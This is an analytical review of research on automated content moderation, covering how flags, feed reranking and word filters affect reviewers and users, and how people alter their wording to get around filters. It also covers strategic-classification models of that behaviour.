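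The table also shows how much the flag, a coloured dot, influenced reviewers. Edits on either side of a cutoff were almost equally likely to be damaging, yet reviewers undid far more of the flagged ones. Either they had been missing a lot of damage without the flag, or they were now undoing good edits because of it.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested whether flags were misleading reviewers by checking how often a third editor restored an edit that a reviewer had removed. If flags were misleading reviewers, third editors should have overturned more of their decisions. When the edits came from unregistered editors, third editors overturned slightly fewer decisions, 2.8% instead of 3.1% at the "likely damaging" threshold and 2.9% instead of 3.3% at the next threshold up. For edits by editors without user pages, there was no detectable change.

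That check is fairly independent, since it rests on a person's opinion of the edit and not on the ORES score. But it is weak, because third editors can see the same flags and nobody looks again at most undone edits. It also misses beginners who get discouraged and leave, which was the loss that Halfaker and colleagues had worried about. The design can't show whether Wikipedia as a whole became fairer after the flags arrived. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare the periods before and after, but the rate of undone edits varied too much over time.

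### Moving partisan animosity down the feed

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a rule from social science and then checked it against a separate measure. They wanted to reduce hostility between supporters of America's two parties. Their construct consisted of eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, including partisan animosity, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased judgment of political facts. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) had already described how to turn survey measures of such attitudes into a target for ranking software.

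The proxy was a language model's count of how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed. If the count was four or more, a browser extension moved the post far down the user's feed on X. This threshold makes the proxy somewhat narrower, because a post that expresses strong contempt for the other party and nothing else might score only one or two and stay where it was.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The first three days were a baseline. In one half of the study, the extension demoted such posts for a random group of participants and left the other participants' feeds alone. In the other half, it added more such posts to the feeds of a random group. All participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

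Demoting the posts cut participants' exposure to them by 91% and warmed participants' feelings towards the other party by 2.1 degrees. Adding such posts cooled feelings by 2.5 degrees. The plausible range for the warming effect is 0.15 to 4.1 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny, but the opposite result from adding posts makes chance a less likely explanation. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that the change equals about three years of the rise in partisan dislike in the United States. In short surveys in the feed, participants also reported 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, but these differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

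Feelings towards opponents differ from a language model's count of attitudes in posts, so measuring them could have shown that the rule was useless. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it unlikely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. However, feeling two degrees warmer towards Republicans does not necessarily make someone listen to one in conversation.

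The effect on the platform's engagement is less settled. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change. Piccardi and colleagues published the final version in *Science* in November 2025. According to ScienceBlog, people whose feeds contained less political hostility spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes.

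A much larger trial gives a more reliable estimate of the effects of reranking. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, written by the organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, describes 9,386 people who used one of five alternative ranking algorithms, or none of them, for six months around the 2024 election. Together, the algorithms reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. One of the two most effective algorithms used scores from Jigsaw to promote posts with "bridging" qualities and demote insults and moral outrage. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X.

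Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 standard deviations, and their well-being did not change. These results weaken the assumption that a feed better for society will also be more pleasant to read. They don't refute the finding that hiding toxic posts increased anxiety, because these algorithms moved or added posts and mostly didn't remove friends' posts.

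### Who judged the result

| Study | Outcome | Who or what judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Later comments hidden or deleted | Facebook's own enforcement | Better |
| *Post Guidance for Online Communities* | Posts that stay up | Largely automated rules | Better |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 2022 experiment | Toxicity of participants' own posts | A toxicity classifier | Better |
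| Same experiment | Time and content consumed | Users' behaviour | Lower, which could be good or bad |
| Halfaker and colleagues | Good newcomers who stay | Newcomers' behaviour | Worse |
| TeBlunthuis and colleagues | Decisions overturned | Other editors | Slightly better or unchanged |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | Participants | Better |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Polarisation; experience of the platform | Participants | Slightly better; slightly worse |
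| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, follow-up | Anxiety, depression and loneliness | Participants | Worse |

All three outcomes that depended on a classifier or a rule improved, while some of the independent outcomes improved and others worsened. This could be a coincidence, since there are so few studies and their rules differ so much, but we would also expect this pattern if measuring a rule by its own proxy makes the rule look better than it is. The independent outcomes have a different weakness, because each covers only one consequence. For example, a platform could make people warmer towards their opponents but also lonelier.

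None of these researchers had people read the conversations and judge them against the goal. This would be practical on Facebook. Researchers with access could take a few thousand short threads from just above and just below the deletion threshold, remove the comment that crossed it or nearly did, and give the rest to readers who don't know which side a thread came from. The readers could judge whether people answered one another, gave reasons and stayed civil, and whether anyone would have missed the extra comments in the threads where Facebook deleted nothing.

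## How users change their writing in response to a filter

In Reddit's Post Guidance experiment, people submitted fewer posts, but moderators removed about as many as before. To investigate this, *Post Guidance for Online Communities* looked only at users who went on to submit something, and found that those who had seen the guidance were 17.7% more likely to have a post removed by moderators. Its explanation is that some people gave up on posts that broke a rule, while others changed the wording just enough to get past AutoModerator, and moderators then removed those posts. Some of these edits may have been honest attempts to fix a post. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) similarly notes that when people keep posting after receiving a removal explanation, it is unclear whether they have accepted the norm or found a way around it.

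Once a filter starts hiding comments, people write with it in mind, so it has to classify comments unlike those used to set its threshold. On the computer-help forum, a member who enjoys belittling newcomers might do so without using insults. Another, who only wants to warn people about dangerous commands, might avoid every word she thinks could trigger the filter, including some that have no effect on it. A third might stop posting after the filter hides his greeting to a friend.

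### A model of the writer's choice

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) introduced *strategic classification*, which treats the problem as a game. The decision maker announces a classifier, and people then change the information it uses, which takes some effort, to get the result they want. The decision maker should therefore choose the classifier that will be most accurate after people have responded. Suppose anyone on the forum would lower a comment's score by up to 0.1 to keep it visible, but no further. To hide the comments that would originally have scored above 0.8, the owners should set the threshold at 0.7. Someone whose harmless comment scores 0.75 then has to rewrite it too.

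Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, apply this game to posts about a harmful trend, such as an election rumour. Users gain attention by leaning towards the trend, but they dislike straying from what they really want to say. With a single dimension and a trend of strength 1, a user's payoff is

z − c(z − x)² if the post stays up, and −c(z − x)² if the filter hides it.

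Here x is how far the user's honest post would support the rumour, z is how far the published post does, and c is the penalty for straying from the honest post. Without a filter, the user's best choice is z = x + 1/(2c), so if c = 1, everyone exaggerates by 0.5.

Suppose three users have honest views, x, of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5, and a filter hides everything above 0.6. The first would have posted at 0.9 but now posts at 0.6, for a payoff of 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56. The second also moves down to 0.6, with the same payoff. Moving to 0.6 would give the third a payoff of 0.6 − 0.81 = −0.21, so he posts his honest view and the filter hides it.

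Ahmadi and colleagues call (z − x)² *distortion*, and want the filter to prevent as much of it as possible. They count it only for users whose honest posts the filter would allow, because they consider it an improvement when other users tone their posts down. They weigh this goal against free speech, which they count as violated when the filter would hide what a user would have posted without it.

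| Threshold | Distortion prevented | Preferred posts the filter would hide | Posts hidden after users adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.21 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 2 |

Tightening the filter helps at first because it discourages exaggeration. Past a certain point, it prevents less distortion and hides more people's honest views. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, in their model, a filter never increases distortion compared with having none. They advise platforms to set the threshold where many posts lie close to it rather than suppress everything about a topic. Finding the best filter that keeps lost speech within a limit is NP-hard even for simple linear filters, so no known method is always fast on large problems. Their approximate method gave sensible results on simulated data, but they did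 not test it on real posts.

The result is encouraging because it shows that users can adapt in the way a platform wants. But it depends on the filter measuring what a post says, so that users can satisfy it only by saying something milder. Disguising a word changes a post's score without changing its meaning to readers, yet the model would count this as movement away from the trend.

The model also assumes that users know exactly where the threshold is and calculate their best response to it. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) tries to make this assumption more realistic. Hardt and colleagues relied on a stronger assumption, about the effort needed to change a text, to prove that the best classifier is a simple threshold. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that under this assumption, changing one version of a text into another takes no effort in at least one direction,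 which seems unrealistic.

### New spellings after a ban

In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) found that users had created 672 altered spellings of 17 restricted tags. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts with the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the wider community's posts did. The people who took up the new tags may have been more unwell to begin with, so this comparison can't establish the claim in the article's full headline that banning words makes things worse. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to sources of help.

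The spellings might have changed even without Instagram's ban, as spellings online often do. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) tested this by comparing Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted the tags. Altered spellings appeared in 51.9% of 2.4 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 and in 15.0% of 4,043 tweets. Their share on Instagram rose by 13.1 percentage points after the ban, while their share on Twitter did not change significantly. The Instagram spellings also moved further from the originals over time.

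The 51.9% may be too high, because the researchers could not search directly for many of the banned tags and so probably missed posts that used only those tags. This omission is less likely to explain the rise, since they collected posts from before and after the ban in the same way.

Newcomers drove the change in spelling. They arrived using the most altered spellings and gradually went back to ordinary ones, while the next newcomers altered theirs even more. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have been proving that they belonged or trying to claim a tag of their own. Some may also have been banned members with new accounts. If so, the ban caused part of the apparent turnover.

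In *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) looked for posts that a tag rule could not reach. She found accounts through profile searches on Instagram and recommendations on Tumblr, and coded 2,612 of their posts by hand. Only 779, or 30%, had any hashtag. Members recognised one another by other signs, and some wrote in their profiles that they were not promoting anything, apparently to reassure moderators. Gerrard had no sample from before the ban, so she can't show how many people stopped using hashtags because of it. Whatever the reason, a rule that checked only hashtags would have missed the 70% of these posts that had none.

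The platforms also undermined their own rule by recommending such material. After Gerrard browsed it, Pinterest emailed her more of it almost daily, and Instagram and Tumblr recommended similar posts. She concludes that tag bans do little about people already in these communities, but that the platforms may have meant them to protect curious newcomers. None of these studies measured whether the bans protected newcomers. Gerrard also cautions against treating the communities as simply harmful, since some members find support there that they can't find elsewhere.

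### Avoiding words just in case

Many people with nothing to hide also change their wording. Some write "unalived" for "killed" because they believe a platform will otherwise show their post to fewer people. A newsroom quoted in *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs* began altering words to keep its reporting visible because TikTok had flagged its videos about drug policy and extremism almost immediately.

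*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) has the largest recent count of altered words. It examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese-language videos that retell film plots. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also publish on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Creators usually altered a word only in the caption and spoke it normally. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos had at least one altered word. Words about killing were altered most, though in only 5.5% of their uses. The true figures are higher, because the study counted only one kind of substitution.

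The creators seem to have been guessing at the rules. Zhao restored the original words in a sample of the captions and ran them through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky language. Of 171 words that creators had altered, the tools flagged only 61. The tools also flagged unaltered words thousands of times. Creators often avoided words such as "first" and "most", which Chinese law restricts in advertising. A Douyin vice-president said this restriction covered only e-commerce and that some of the supposed word bans were rumours.

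Creators had more to lose from moderation in videos where they read out an advertisement, yet they altered fewer words overall in them. Compared with the same channels' other videos from those days, they altered superlatives more often (3.0% of uses against 2.2%) and words about the police less often (1.3% against 3.3%). Creators may therefore be more selective when a platform states its rules clearly. However, only 498 videos contained such advertisements, and Zhao inferred the creators' reasons without asking them. State censorship in China also gives people reasons for caution unrelated to a platform's filter.

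For *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), Ungless, Markl and Ross surveyed 627 people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. TikTok had removed something posted by 12.8% of them, by their own account, and 14.1% believed it had limited a post's reach. Non-binary respondents were more convinced than men that TikTok censored posts about social justice, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported losing such posts. The survey had only 24 non-binary respondents, so it could easily have missed a difference. People may also base their beliefs about censorship on what happens to their friends. In the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), a researcher says that all kinds of users change their language, but that the people most afraid of suppression came mainly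 from marginalised groups.

A filter can therefore discourage acceptable speech without acting on any post. If a gay member of the forum stops using the word "queer" because he has heard that the software penalises it, no mistake will appear in the logs. The loss may also spread. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that when people act on their beliefs about an algorithm, their behaviour ends up shaping it, whether or not those beliefs are right. If friendly uses of a word disappear, a classifier trained on later posts will have mostly hostile examples to learn from, much like the early classifier that learned to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse.

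### People who stop posting

A forum's average toxicity score can improve when people leave, even if no one behaves better. Suppose ten members write comments that average 0.7 for toxicity and ninety write comments that average 0.1, all posting equally often. The forum's average is 0.16. If five of the first ten leave, it falls to about 0.13. It falls by the same amount whether those five were bullies or friends who swear at one another.

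*Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) examines the Great Ban, Reddit's mass closure of communities in 2020. Toxicity fell, but some users left the site or became less active, and people who move elsewhere may behave worse there. A platform may want people who came to abuse others to leave, so it needs to know who left as well as how many.

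There is little evidence about ordinary users who leave because of a filter. Only one former user in Ungless and colleagues' survey gave too much moderation as a reason for quitting TikTok. But only about 20 respondents (3%) had quit, and the question did not cover people who still watch videos but no longer post.

Filtering can also have no visible effect on participation. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the second, Nextdoor stopped showing half of the users posts and comments that scored 0.70 or more on Perspective. Those users saw 95% fewer offensive posts, but they visited and posted about as much as the others, and wrote about as many offensive posts. Nextdoor randomised readers, not writers, and did not tell writers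 that some people could no longer see their posts. The trials are therefore evidence against the idea that a cleaner feed makes people participate more, but they can't show how writers respond when they know that a filter has hidden their posts.

### Tightening and retraining

Lowering a threshold to catch hostile members who slip under it can go wrong, as the invented figures below show. The example is a hypothetical forum that receives the same mix of comments each week, where 40 of the 60 most openly hostile writers learn to stay just under the threshold.

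| Stage | Hostile comments hidden | Harmless comments hidden | Hostile share of hidden comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.8, first week | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 40 hostile writers adapt | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Owners lower the threshold to 0.5 | 60 | 120 | 33% |
| The same 40 adapt again | 20 | 120 | 14% |

By the last row the filter catches no more hostility than it did before the owners lowered the threshold, and it hides six times as many harmless comments. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart drift, and it happens because the people who most want to get past the filter study it hardest. The harmless writers don't know that they are near a limit. If they found out and began avoiding words, the third column would shrink, but the burden would only have moved to what they no longer felt able to say. (Facebook's ranking had the reverse effect on publishers, who wrote angrier posts to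 gain points.)

Retraining the classifier on new comments avoids some of this, because retraining can change which comments score highest instead of moving the limit. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) describes the main difficulty. The platform has to improve the classifier using only what people chose to publish after adapting, without knowing what they would have written otherwise or how burdensome the change was.

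Retraining a filter has a fair chance of keeping up with disguised words when readers still have to understand them, because once enough people know a substitute word, labellers can learn it too. Perspective got better at recognising disguised swear words after Jigsaw retrained it. Language models may speed this up. Zhao fine-tuned GPT-4o with only 20 extra examples and used it to find candidates for a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. Zhao checked every entry by hand, but could not say how many terms the model had missed.

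Retraining a filter can keep up with users only if new labels arrive faster than new substitutes for filtered words, and only if those labels cover comments the filter left up. If a forum labels only the comments it has hidden, the training data will contain no examples of what got through. Retraining also does little when users substitute a common word with innocent uses or switch to polite contempt, unless labellers can see the surrounding conversation.

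### Adaptation or ordinary language change

People coined euphemisms for death and sex long before automated moderation, so a new word is weak evidence that a filter caused it. People can also keep using a word coined to get around moderation when they no longer need it for that. Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that altered wording on TikTok had spread to videos at little risk of removal, where people used it to be playful, to comment on society or to show which side they were on. A count of altered words, such as Zhao's, therefore includes both words used to avoid the filter and words used for other reasons.

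Stewart and colleagues offer two clues for distinguishing the effect of a ban from ordinary language change. One is when the language changed on Instagram, which had a ban, compared with Twitter, which did not. The other is how individuals' writing changed over time. Beer forum members in earlier research kept the vocabulary of their early days as the community moved on, whereas the Instagram members dropped their altered spellings and returned to standard ones. Neither clue is conclusive. The two sites had somewhat different users, and words travel between sites, so a ban on one can change the language of the other and make the ban's effect look smaller than it was.

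A platform could see more clearly how a word filter changes users' vocabulary by introducing it in randomly chosen communities first and comparing them with the rest. It could then remove the filter from some of those communities. If the blocked words returned only there, the filter had probably been keeping them away. If they didn't return, their substitutes might have become ordinary language, or members might not have believed the filter was gone.
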